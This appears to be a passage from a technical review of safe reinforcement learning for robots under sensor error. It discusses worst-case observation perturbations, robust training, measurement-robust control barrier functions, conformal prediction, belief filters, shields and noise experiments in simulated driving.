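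The bound's weakness at long horizons is only partly due to the proof. Suppose each wrong reading has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible mistake, after which the policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The expected extra cost is then 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9 but 50 at 0.99, half the maximum. A bound that uses only the error size and the smoothness has to allow for such cases. For a tighter bound, the designer would need to show that the system can recover from a wrong action.

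Later work improved the formula without removing this difficulty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant in a widely used bound on lost reward. The corrected bound is 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation between the actions taken with correct and wrong readings, where R is the largest reward per step in absolute value. The correction raises the constant by 10% at a discount factor of 0.9 and by 1% at 0.99. Applying the same inequality to constraint cost in the example above gives a bound of 2 units of extra cost at 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. The bound of 200 is much lower than 983 but still twice the possible maximum.

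Total variation is also a crude measure for robots with continuous actions, because it treats steering angles of 10.0 and 10.1 degrees as entirely different. A deterministic policy that responds continuously to its readings therefore has no finite L. If the action changes one-for-one with the reading and the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, L is about 4.

### Random and worst-case errors in simulation

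Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundaries, and each step outside them counts as one constraint violation, as does each step above a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. The error limit ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Every method used PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained RL algorithm, with 5 random seeds and 50 test episodes per seed.

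They tested each policy with errors intended to maximize its constraint cost and, separately, with errors intended to maximize its reward. Raising the reward is dangerous in a tempting problem because any policy that earns more than the constrained optimum must exceed the cost limit. Each cell in the table gives the average reward on clean readings, followed by the higher of the two average costs under these errors.

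| Task | Ordinary training | Trained with random noise | Trained with cost-raising errors | Trained with reward-raising errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 557 / 184 | 506 / 0.02 | 498 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 343 / 33 | 263 / 13 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 698 / 81 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 430 / 95 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 729 / 23 | 310 / 11 | 358 / 6.8 |
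| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 140 / 55 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

In Car-Run, the policy trained with random noise had zero cost on clean readings and an average cost of 1 under random errors of the same maximum size. Under worst-case errors, its cost was about 184 in 200-step episodes. Training with random noise therefore gave almost no protection against errors that consistently push the policy in a harmful direction.

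The constraint cost, 184 here, counts violations but doesn't measure their severity. The noise-trained car's reward, which mainly measures distance, rose by only 5% under these errors, from 557 to 584, so the car probably spent most of each episode a few percent above the speed limit. Whether that matters depends on what the limit protects. Ordinary training had taught the car to drive just below the limit, so a small error was enough to push it over.

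Monitoring only the reward would not reveal the problem, because with ordinary training the car's reward rose from 561 to 625 while it was breaking the limit. Errors intended to lower the reward were much less dangerous. In the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tested them, the ordinary policy's average cost stayed below 1.2. A robustness test based on lost reward can therefore miss the errors that matter most for safety.

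### What robust training achieves and costs

Liu and colleagues train a policy against worst-case errors by adding them to its readings while it collects experience and requiring it to respect the cost limit despite them. They increase the error size gradually, because strong errors at the start make the policy too cautious to explore. In Car-Run, this training reduced the cost under worst-case errors to almost zero, but it also reduced the reward without errors from 561 to 506. Under worst-case errors, the robust car's reward rose to 553, still below what the ordinary car earns just under the speed limit. The robust car apparently learned to drive slowly enough that the errors could speed it up without causing a violation.

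The loss of reward was much larger in other tasks. In Car-Circle, training with cost-raising errors lowered the reward from 447 to 270, a loss of 40%. The loss also depends on how close the original policy was to the optimum. With another algorithm, FOCOPS, training with reward-raising errors reduced the worst-case cost in Car-Circle from 49 to 1.6 with no loss of reward, but the ordinary FOCOPS policy had earned a reward of only 304.

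In theory, a policy that respects the limit under the worst cost-raising errors respects it under every error within ε. The experiments don't establish this, because they relied on a numerical search that may miss the worst errors. For the ordinary Ant-Run policy, the search for cost-raising errors produced a cost of 66, but the search for reward-raising errors produced a cost of 121, so the first search had not found the maximum. Policies trained with cost-raising errors exceeded the limit of 5 in five of the six tasks when tested with reward-raising errors. Policies trained with reward-raising errors did better, but still exceeded the limit in three tasks.

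An alternative is to penalise the policy during training for reacting differently to similar readings, which makes it smoother. In Car-Run, this penalty reduced the worst-case cost from 184 to 14 with a smaller loss of reward, but in Car-Circle the worst-case cost rose from 89 to 126. When Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with cost-raising or reward-raising errors in Ant-Circle, the robot hardly moved, with zero cost and almost no reward.

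*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a different ranking, in which the smoothness penalty reduced the harm from observation errors and adversarial training protected inconsistently. A designer can't assume that either method will work on a new task without testing it. The penalty's weight also matters. Andam and colleagues set a minimum for the worst-case reward and adjust the weight during training, just as constrained RL adjusts its penalty for violations. This avoids searching over fixed weights, but the minimum applies to reward, so constraint cost would still need a separate limit.

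### How well worst-case errors describe real sensors

A worst-case test with an error limit of 0.05 includes a sensor with a constant bias of 0.05. It also includes several sensors that all read too high in the same weather, provided each stays within the limit. Random-noise tests usually leave out such cases because they draw each error independently. The designer does not need to know how probable these cases are to include them in a worst-case test.

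The worst case is far too pessimistic for independent noise, because a car's inertia evens out small random changes in its actions but not a persistent push. A real sensor with errors of up to 0.05 could therefore give the noise-trained car almost any cost between 1 and 184. To narrow this range, an engineer would have to measure how the errors depend on each other and on the state.

The model also leaves out errors larger than ε. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If its standard deviation is a third of ε, the error in a single reading exceeds ε 0.27% of the time, but the chance of at least one such error in 200 independent readings is 42%. A missed obstacle can change a distance reading by many metres, and an ε large enough to include it might leave no useful policy that satisfies the constraint. A sensing model with explicit detection and miss probabilities describes such faults better.

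*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes errors more like those of a drifting sensor by limiting how much the error can change from one step to the next. However, this limit grows at each step in proportion to the size of the last error. With errors of size 0.05 and a growth factor of 0.1, the limit rises by 0.005 per step, so after at most 20 steps the error can jump freely between −0.05 and 0.05. If the overall limit ε on error size stays the same, these time-coupled errors are a subset of those that Liu and colleagues allow, so the true worst case can't be more harmful than theirs.

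Xu and colleagues train a policy using a direct estimate of its worst-case cost. For each state, their method computes the set of actions the policy might take on readings within the error limit. A network then learns to estimate the highest future cost these actions could cause, and training keeps this estimate below the cost limit. The method doesn't need to construct particular sensing errors, but its estimate is only as accurate as the network.

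They report that their policy's average costs ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 across four tasks under time-coupled errors, compared with 0.4 to 29 for a policy trained with cost-raising errors. Under ordinary cost-raising errors, their policy had a higher cost than the other policy in all four tasks. These numbers need an independent check because at least three pairs of means and standard deviations in their tables are identical to entries for other robots and tasks in Liu and colleagues' tables.

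### From tests to guarantees

Since 2022, research has moved towards more efficient training and provable bounds, but much of it still concerns reward rather than safety. For example, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) develops worst-case training for off-policy RL, which can reuse old experience, but its objective has no safety constraint. Liu and colleagues had left off-policy training to future work.

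Li, Panda and Xiang derive a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the worst error in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026). Their policy adds its own Gaussian noise to each reading before choosing an action. A sensing error then only shifts the centre of this noise, and if the shift is small, the distributions with and without the error largely overlap. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the overlap is 92% for an error of 0.01, 62% for 0.05 and 5% for 0.2. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most the fraction that doesn't overlap, which is 0.08 for an error of 0.01. They extend this reasoning to exponential utility and use simulated runs to calculate a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence.

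They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, a pole on a cart and a machine replacement problem. Policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher guaranteed values than risk-neutral ones, especially when the permitted error was large. This was true even when the guarantee was for average reward. With stronger risk aversion, the guaranteed values fell again because the policies became too conservative. The best degree of risk aversion for training can therefore differ from the one in the designer's objective.

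The error limit in this guarantee applies to the whole run, and the derivation assumes that only the first reading is wrong. A bias of 0.05 at each of 200 steps adds up to about 0.7 by the usual measure, the square root of the sum of squared errors. At that size the overlap is nearly zero, so the guarantee is better suited to a brief glitch than to a miscalibrated sensor. It also sets a minimum for reward but no maximum for constraint cost. The car in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have met any reward minimum while speeding.

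## Safety filters that allow for measurement error

Worst-case bounds on a policy's constraint cost are often too loose to use, because they depend on how strongly the policy reacts to each wrong reading. A safety filter avoids this dependence by checking every action just before the robot carries it out and replacing any that could lead to an unsafe state. Its safety guarantee therefore holds for any policy, even a neural network still in training. But its checks rely on the same imperfect readings as the policy.

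### A speed limit that depends on clearance

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle and its controller can set the speed v directly. The filter permits speeds up to a constant k times the remaining clearance h. With k = 1 per second, the vehicle may drive at 5 m/s when it is 5 metres away and at 1 m/s when it is 1 metre away. Even if the vehicle always drives at the limit, the clearance shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

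The clearance serves here as a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the example, α(h) = kh and dh/dt = −v. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and may not decrease, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter picks the closest action that satisfies it.

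Such an action must exist in every safe state. A vehicle that follows v = kh with k = 1 brakes at 5 m/s² from 5 metres away, but from 20 metres it would have to brake at 20 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The designer of a real filter therefore has to shrink the safe set to states from which the vehicle can still stop.

Now suppose the sensor reads half a metre too far, so the estimated clearance is 5 metres when the true one is 4.5. A vehicle that drives at the limit crosses the true boundary after 2.3 seconds, still moving at 0.5 m/s, and comes to rest half a metre beyond it. If the designer knows that the error is at most ε, the filter can subtract it:

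v ≤ k(ĥ − ε)

where ĥ is the estimated clearance. With ε = 0.5 metres, the permitted speed at an estimated 5 metres falls from 5 to 4.5 m/s. The vehicle stops when the estimate reaches 0.5 metres, and its true clearance is then between 0 and 1 metre. Sensor error therefore has a direct price in clearance, which can be up to twice the error bound.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived the general rule. Their filter evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state x̂ and demands a reserve:

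dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

L₁ limits how much the effect of the system's own motion on h can differ between neighbouring states. L₂ limits the same kind of difference in α(h), and L₃ limits it in the effect of the action u on h. In the vehicle example, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is k, which gives the speed rule above. If L₃ is positive, the reserve grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state estimate then also makes the predicted effect of the action wrong.

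If ε is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. In practice, engineers add a slack term so that the filter always returns an action, but Dean and colleagues note that the filter may then not enforce safety. Their proof also assumes that each state always produces the same measurement and that the measurement determines the state uniquely. These assumptions can hold for a camera whose learned position estimates make the same error every time in a given state, but not for random noise or a pedestrian hidden behind a truck.

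### Error bounds for a learned camera model

For a perception module trained on images, the error is usually smaller where there were many similar training examples. Dean and colleagues express this as

error ≤ Lγ + σ/√n

where n is the number of training images taken within a distance γ of the current state, L describes how much the error can vary over that distance, and σ describes the noise in the training labels. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 metres and σ = 1 metre, 25 nearby images give a bound of 0.3 metres and 100 images give 0.2. If there are no images nearby, there is no bound.

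The designer can also use the formula in reverse to decide where to collect data. With the same numbers, a state where the filter tolerates an error of 0.3 metres needs about 25 nearby images, but one where it tolerates only 0.15 metres needs about 400. So evenly spread training data can waste effort in some places and leave the filter without a valid action in others. The formula is a simplified model of learning error. For one class of regression methods, Dean and colleagues relate it to a bound that holds with high probability.

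They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A regression model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated its position and pitch angle, and the filter allowed for an error of up to 0.2. The Segway left the safe range of pitch angles and rates with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter. However, the largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover this run. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ were also estimated from a grid of sample points, which can miss the steepest places.

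### The Segway trial

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues then ran the first physical experiment with such a filter in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). A Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and had to stay within 2 metres of its starting position. It estimated its position with a stereo camera and commercial tracking software. The researchers chose an error bound of 0.4 metres by comparing these estimates with motion-capture measurements.

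A Segway has to lean back to brake, and its wheels must first run ahead of its body to make it lean, so a simple speed rule is not enough. The filter therefore simulates a backup controller one second into the future. It permits an action only if the backup controller could still bring the Segway to a balanced position without crossing the limit. It repeats this check, including the allowance for sensor error, 250 times per second.

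With the same filter but no allowance, the estimated position stayed within the limit while the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the allowance, both stayed within it. A simulation with a constant error of 0.4 metres gave the same results, except that the Segway without the allowance crossed the limit after 3 seconds.

The trial shows that the method can run on a small onboard computer and that camera error can be large enough to matter. It gives little evidence of how often the 0.4-metre bound holds, because Cosner and colleagues do not report how many runs they made. Position estimates from this kind of tracking also tend to drift with distance, so a bound measured over a few metres may fail on a longer drive. As in the vehicle example, a 0.4-metre error bound can make a robot stop up to 0.8 metres short of its limit, which is 40% of the space the Segway had.

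### Noise without an upper limit

No finite ε covers every error if the noise is Gaussian, so a common choice is three standard deviations. If only errors in one direction are dangerous, the error in a single reading exceeds this allowance with a probability of 0.135%. Over 1,000 independent readings, which a sensor delivering ten readings per second produces in less than two minutes, the probability that at least one error exceeds it is about 74%. A probabilistic guarantee for each step therefore does not ensure safety over a whole journey.

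An allowance of 4.3 standard deviations would reduce the probability over 1,000 readings to about 1%, and an hour of driving at the same rate of readings would require 5.0 for the same probability. The extra clearance is modest, but these numbers depend on the noise being Gaussian far beyond the range in which anyone has much data, since an error of more than five standard deviations in one direction should occur only about once in 3.5 million readings.

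An exceedance does not always cause an accident. In the vehicle example, if the allowance is 0.5 metres and a single reading is 0.6 metres too high, the vehicle travels 0.1 m/s above the safe speed for a tenth of a second, which adds 1 centimetre of travel. Persistent errors are rarer but more dangerous. If each error lasts for 100 readings, the 1,000 readings contain 10 independent chances of an exceedance, and the probability falls to 1.3%. But when an exceedance does occur, the vehicle can act on the error for ten seconds.

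### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, estimates an error bound without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. The engineer first collects calibration data, which are readings that have known true values and were not used to train the perception module. The engineer then sorts the module's errors on these n readings from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 readings and δ = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

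If the next reading comes from the same conditions as the calibration data, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the errors, so the probability that it is one of the 95 smallest is at least 95%.

This argument requires the errors in the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A safety filter can break this condition. If the engineer calibrates the sensor under one policy and then installs a filter that keeps the vehicle further from obstacles, the camera records different scenes and its errors may change. Training the policy further has the same effect.

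Even with exchangeable data, the 95% is an average over all conditions. If 10% of the calibration readings come from rainy days, the bound could hold for 99% of the dry readings and only 59% of the rainy ones. A vehicle that drives in rain all day would then have much less protection than the nominal 95%.

Small failure probabilities also require a lot of data. If the engineer adds up the risks of the individual readings, limiting the risk over 1,000 readings to 1% requires δ = 0.001%, and so at least 99,999 calibration readings. The engineer can instead record the largest error in each complete run and calibrate on those maxima, which takes at least 99 runs. The total number of readings is about the same, but the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. This is a considerable advantage when errors persist, as they do with mud on a lens.

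### Filters on the belief

A fixed ε treats a robot that has just received a good position reading in the same way as one that has been without readings for ten seconds. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, instead apply the barrier condition to the belief, which they compute with a Kalman filter. For a drone in front of a wall, the condition for a safe belief is

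2 − μ − zσ ≥ 0

where the wall is at 2 metres, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drone's estimated position, and z depends on the permitted risk. For a 10% risk, z is 1.28. If σ is 0.5 metres, the mean must stay at least 0.64 metres from the wall. The allowance grows while the drone flies without readings and shrinks when a reading arrives. (The left side of the condition is the value at risk, the clearance that the drone exceeds with a probability of 90%.)

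Between readings, the belief changes smoothly and the filter can keep it in the safe set. A new reading makes the mean jump by an amount that can't be predicted exactly. Vahs and colleagues bound the probability that this jump takes the belief out of the safe set. Suppose the drone's belief is exactly at the edge, with σ = 0.5 metres, and a reading arrives whose noise has the same standard deviation. The reading reduces σ to 0.35 metres, so the required distance falls by 0.19 metres to 0.45 metres. But there is about a 30% probability that the mean moves towards the wall by more than 0.19 metres, which takes the belief out of the safe set. To reduce that probability to 1%, the filter has to keep another 0.63 metres of distance in advance, which doubles the clearance required by uncertainty.

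The risk limit applies at each moment, not to the whole flight. The computed belief is exact only for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and Vahs and colleagues leave its mismatch with the true belief to future work. The method can make up to 1,000 decisions per second. In tests on a small quadrotor with wind and varying sensor quality, it was safer than filters that used only the estimated state.

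A Gaussian belief can be badly wrong when a robot could be in either of two similar-looking corridors. In *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, Vahs and Tumova (2023) instead represent the belief with particles and require the CVaR of the clearance to be at least zero. CVaR here is the mean of the smallest clearance values, because low clearance is the bad outcome.

Suppose 960 of 1,000 particles are 4 metres outside a danger zone and 40 are 2 metres inside it. The probability of being inside is 4%, so the robot passes a test that permits 5%. The mean clearance of the worst 50 particles is −0.8 metres, so the robot fails the CVaR test at the 5% level. With a Gaussian belief of the same mean and variance, the CVaR would be +1.3 metres and the robot would pass.

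Particles can also miss a danger altogether. If the robot has a 1% probability of being in the danger zone, a set of 200 independent particles has none there in 13% of cases. Vahs and Tumova therefore use a cautious lower estimate of CVaR that allows for the limited number of particles. They tested the filter on a wheeled robot that located itself with LiDAR and had to avoid an area its sensors could not recognise as dangerous. Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, extend belief filters to moving surroundings. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) applies them to random sets, which can represent an unknown number of objects.

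### Noise that depends on the state

The Kalman filter in these methods normally assumes the same noise everywhere, although the errors of a camera may grow with distance or in places unlike those in the training data. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, use a sensing model with a random scale error p:

z = (1 + p)x + v

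where z is the reading, x the true position and v ordinary noise. A modified Kalman filter includes p when it computes the belief and gives less weight to readings where the scale error is large. The safety condition uses CVaR at a level of 0.1%. Walia and colleagues describe this as equivalent to a 0.1% limit on the probability of a violation, but it is slightly stricter. For a Gaussian belief, it requires a distance of 3.4 standard deviations instead of 3.1.

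In their first simulation, a robot drives towards a target at position 6 but must not pass position 5, and its sensor reads about 10% too high. The robot's furthest position averaged 4.64 with the ordinary Kalman filter and 4.96 with the modified one. The true position never crossed the limit in any of the 100 runs with either filter; only the ordinary filter's estimate did. In this simulation, the modified filter therefore removed unnecessary caution but did not prevent any accidents.

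The error happened to be in the safe direction. If the sensor had read 10% too low, the ordinary filter would have let the robot go about half a unit past the limit of 5 before the estimate reached it. Walia and colleagues also gave the modified filter the simulation's exact error statistics. Because the scale error hardly varied around its mean of 10%, ordinary calibration would have removed most of it.

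The second simulation, in which a vehicle follows a wavy path and gets a reading only every 10 seconds, shows a clearer difference in safety. About 14% of the runs with the ordinary filter failed, and the vehicle did not recover in any of them. No run failed with the modified filter. The ordinary filter underestimated the error. Its average computed variance was less than half that of the modified filter, although the vehicle strayed about ten times as far from its path when using the ordinary filter.

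### A certificate for occluded driving

A belief about visible objects does not help with a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a parked truck. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, replace the clearance in the barrier condition with a probability. Ψ is the probability that the vehicle avoids a collision throughout a future time window, given what it can currently observe. The vehicle may only take actions for which

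rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where ε is now the permitted risk and η is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 5% and η = 0.2, a vehicle with Ψ = 97% may let this probability fall by 0.4 percentage points per second. If Ψ drops below 95%, the vehicle has to act so that it rises again.

Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of safety over the window then stays at or above 1 − ε, averaged over the situations the vehicle may be in. The proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a sufficiently safe state, that a permitted action exists at every step, and that the models of the vehicle and the pedestrians are correct. To find Ψ, they simulate many approaches from each combination of position and speed, with pedestrians appearing at random times, and store the share of safe runs in a table.

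They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a truck hiding pedestrians who cross at 1 m/s. The table gives the results for a vehicle that starts 120 metres before the crossing, travelling at 6 m/s, with a required safety probability of 95%.

| Method | Safe runs | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Fixed braking whenever there is any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
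| Planned stop at the crossing | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Planner that assumes worst-case hidden pedestrians | 90% | 29.2 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving policy | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Speed control without regard to hidden risk | 74% | 9.3 s |

The certificate was the fastest of the three methods that avoided collisions in at least 95% of runs. But each result comes from 50 runs, so 98% means one collision. The 95% confidence interval for that collision rate extends to 10.6%, so the experiment alone does not confirm that the true rate is below 5%. Wang and colleagues point out that the worst-case planner had collisions because its model of the vehicle was inaccurate, so its 90% result provides little evidence about worst-case assumptions for pedestrians.

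Their algorithm also differs slightly from the theorem. It doesn't check the ordinary controller while Ψ is above the threshold, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at every step. More importantly, the pedestrians in the test follow the same random pattern as those used to compute the table of probabilities. The table would be wrong for a street where children run out at 3 m/s.

A risk of 5% is far too high for a real crossing. If the permitted risk were one in a million, an engineer who estimates Ψ by counting simulated collisions would need many millions of runs for each table entry.

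### Shields that track the possible states

For problems with a finite number of states, a filter can work without probabilities. The shield that Carr and colleagues use for partially observable problems tracks the belief support, the set of all states that are still possible. After each action, it updates the set to the states that the system could have moved to and that could have produced the new reading. It then permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid every bad state and eventually reach its goal, whichever possible state is the true one.

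In the lava problem, suppose the sensor can report any state from anywhere, so its readings never rule out any state. The shield blocks "right" at first, because the robot could be in state 4, next to the lava. After one step to the left, only state 1 and the goal are possible, so two steps to the right are safe. This sequence of one step left and two steps right was also the best one without any sensing. If instead the sensor is never wrong by more than one state, an initial reading of "state 2" rules out state 4, and the robot may go right immediately.

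The shield depends only on which sensing errors are possible, so it is the same whether a detector misses 10% or 30% of obstacles. Errors in these rates would distort a belief filter's estimates, but they do not affect the shield. The protection fails if the designer wrongly assumes that a miss is impossible. If a miss is always possible, no number of "clear" readings is enough to meet the shield's zero-risk rule. Scarbro and Mangal's shields use confidence intervals for the error rates, which lets them permit more actions but makes them more sensitive to errors in those rates.

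To compute the shield, the designer needs a partial model of the system. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model can include extra transitions, but a missing one can invalidate the guarantee. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, though not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues assume the observation model is known, so the designer must also know which readings each state can produce.

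The tests of the shield used six small grid tasks. The table shows the average number of runs with a violation for the learning algorithm REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 runs.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

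Without a shield, 63% of the training runs included a violation. If its model is correct, the shield rules out accidents during training, which the guarantees on learning speed do not. After the shield was gradually removed, the policy had learned to avoid most of the actions that the shield used to block, but five violations remained, so the policy had not fully replaced the shield.

Shielding often made learning faster as well. In a maze with traps, an unshielded agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The shielded agent therefore saw the reward much more often. Giving the agent the set of possible states as an extra input also helped it learn, but did not make it safe, because this set describes the past and does not show which actions are dangerous.

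The benefit was small where the shield rarely had to intervene. In a task where the agent must evade a faster robot, random actions reached the goal in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it. Two of the five learning algorithms, DQN and DDQN, struggled to find the best policy even with a shield. The tasks were also small. Among those with available figures, the simplest had 270 states and took 6 seconds of computation. Finding a winning policy can take exponential time in the worst case.

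### The condition behind every guarantee

Each of these filters assumes a bound on what the sensor can miss or get wrong, and its guarantee holds only if the error stays within that bound. If the vehicle's range sensor can be wrong by 0.8 metres and the filter allows for 0.5, the vehicle can stop 0.3 metres past the limit without the filter detecting a violation. In the Segway trial, the estimated position stayed safe while the true one did not, and only a separate measurement revealed the difference. As with a limit on constraint cost, reward-maximising training can push the policy to the edge of what the filter permits, where an error even slightly above the bound leads to a violation.

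## Simulation experiments that vary what the policy observes

A safety filter's guarantee depends on an assumed bound on the sensor's errors. In a simulator, experimenters can measure how changes in the readings affect accidents without assuming such a bound, because they know the true state and can keep everything else the same. Most of these experiments add noise to the readings that a trained policy receives. Others hide part of the scene, simulate failed sensors or let the policy decide when to take a reading.

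### Noise added after training

*CoPark* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a parking policy by self-play, a form of RL in which copies of the same policy learn by interacting in a shared car park. Training took 4 billion steps in six invented car parks, and the policy always received the exact positions of the eight nearest vehicles. The test used scenes recorded in a real car park. The other vehicles followed their recorded routes but slowed down for the policy's vehicle. To succeed, the policy's vehicle had to stay within 0.8 metres and 10 degrees of its slot, almost stationary, for half a second.

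In the noise test, Wei and colleagues added Gaussian errors to the positions and headings of the other vehicles without retraining the policy. The table shows averages over five training runs, each with a different random seed.

| Noise in position and heading | Success | All collisions | With moving vehicles | With static objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.10 m, 2° | 83.5% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
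| 0.25 m, 5° | 81.2% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 m, 10° | 75.6% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.2% |

Success fell by 1.2, 3.5 and 9.1 percentage points at the three noise levels. At the highest level, additional collisions account for only 3.7 of the 9.1 points, so most of the other failed runs probably timed out. The change at the lowest level is too small to interpret, because the collision rate varied by about 0.7 points between seeds even without noise.

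Collisions with static objects hardly increased. During the parking manoeuvre, the steering stays close to a path that a planner calculated in advance from an exact map, and errors about other vehicles don't change this path. Wei and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage of their design, but they added no noise to the map or the vehicle's own position. A half-metre error in the vehicle's own position would misplace it relative to every wall and parked car.

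Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, added noise to every variable that two driving systems observe on a simulated motorway. One, Plan-R1, is trained by RL with rewards based on traffic rules. The other, their own system REINS, is not trained by RL. REINS selects actions using rules written by a language model and checks the most promising actions by predicting the traffic five steps ahead with a learned model. The noise level is a percentage of each variable's standard deviation. The table gives the share of 20-second episodes with at least one collision, averaged over five seeds.

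| System | No noise | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 5% of frames dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 (trained by RL) | 12.83% | 13.71% | 15.42% | 19.87% | 16.50% |
| REINS (not trained by RL) | 5.67% | 5.92% | 6.51% | 8.14% | 6.88% |

With 10% noise, the collision rate rises by 7.0 percentage points for Plan-R1 and by 2.5 for REINS. The proportional increases are closer, at 55% and 44%, because Plan-R1 had more than twice as many collisions without noise. Cui and colleagues attribute the slower rise for REINS to the margin in its safety thresholds and to its prediction over five steps. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two systems also use their rules differently. Plan-R1 applied the same 15 rules at every step, while REINS retrieved two or three that fitted the situation. Nor is the comparison evidence that RL makes a policy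 fragile. Adding the five-step prediction to Plan-R1 and repeating the noise test would separate some of these effects.

The noise is measured as a percentage of the standard deviation in the simulated traffic, which also makes the result hard to transfer to a real sensor. If the distance to the car ahead has a standard deviation of 20 metres, 10% noise means an error of 2 metres. In denser traffic, where that distance varies less, 10% noise would mean a smaller error, even though a real car would have the same sensor in both cases.

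Both experiments also combine two effects. Adding noise gives the policy less information, and it also makes the policy's sensing model wrong, because the policy learned in training to treat its readings as exact. Retraining with the same noise would remove the second effect, and the remaining increase in collisions would show how much the lost information matters.

### Predicting danger from the same readings

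Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tried to make policies less sensitive to noise by giving them a prediction of how many steps remain before the next safety violation, in addition to their ordinary readings. They trained a second network to make this prediction, which consists of a probability for each of 30 two-step intervals.

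Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five constrained RL algorithms with and without the prediction on 5,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, using four seeds and 3.84 million steps each. The policies measured their surroundings with 120 simulated LiDAR values. A collision added 2 to the constraint cost, as did leaving the road. At test time, they added Gaussian noise to the LiDAR values and ran 500 scenes at each noise level. Without the prediction, the average cost for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the five algorithms, rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise. With the prediction, it stayed below 3 at every noise level they tested.

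The second network calculates its prediction from the same noisy readings, so, as in Majumdar and colleagues' proof, it can't add information about the scene. The benefit must therefore come from how the policy uses its readings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that the prediction made the policy's actions vary less under noise. It reduced the variance by 79.7 percentage points when the noise was 10% of the sensor's range, but by only 3.5 points when the noise was 1%. The difference in cost already appears at low noise, so steadier actions may not fully explain it.

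A steady policy is not necessarily safe either, because a policy that ignored its sensor would be perfectly steady. Without noise, CPO with the prediction had a lower cost than CPO without it (1.52 compared with 2.00) but reached its destination less often (82% compared with 88%). CPO with the prediction was apparently more cautious even without noise, which could account for part of its advantage under noise.

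On scenes from a second dataset, nuPlan, the prediction more than doubled the noise-free cost of two of the five algorithms. Computing it also adds a delay of 52 milliseconds. Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider this a minimal overhead, but a car at 20 metres per second travels about a metre in that time.

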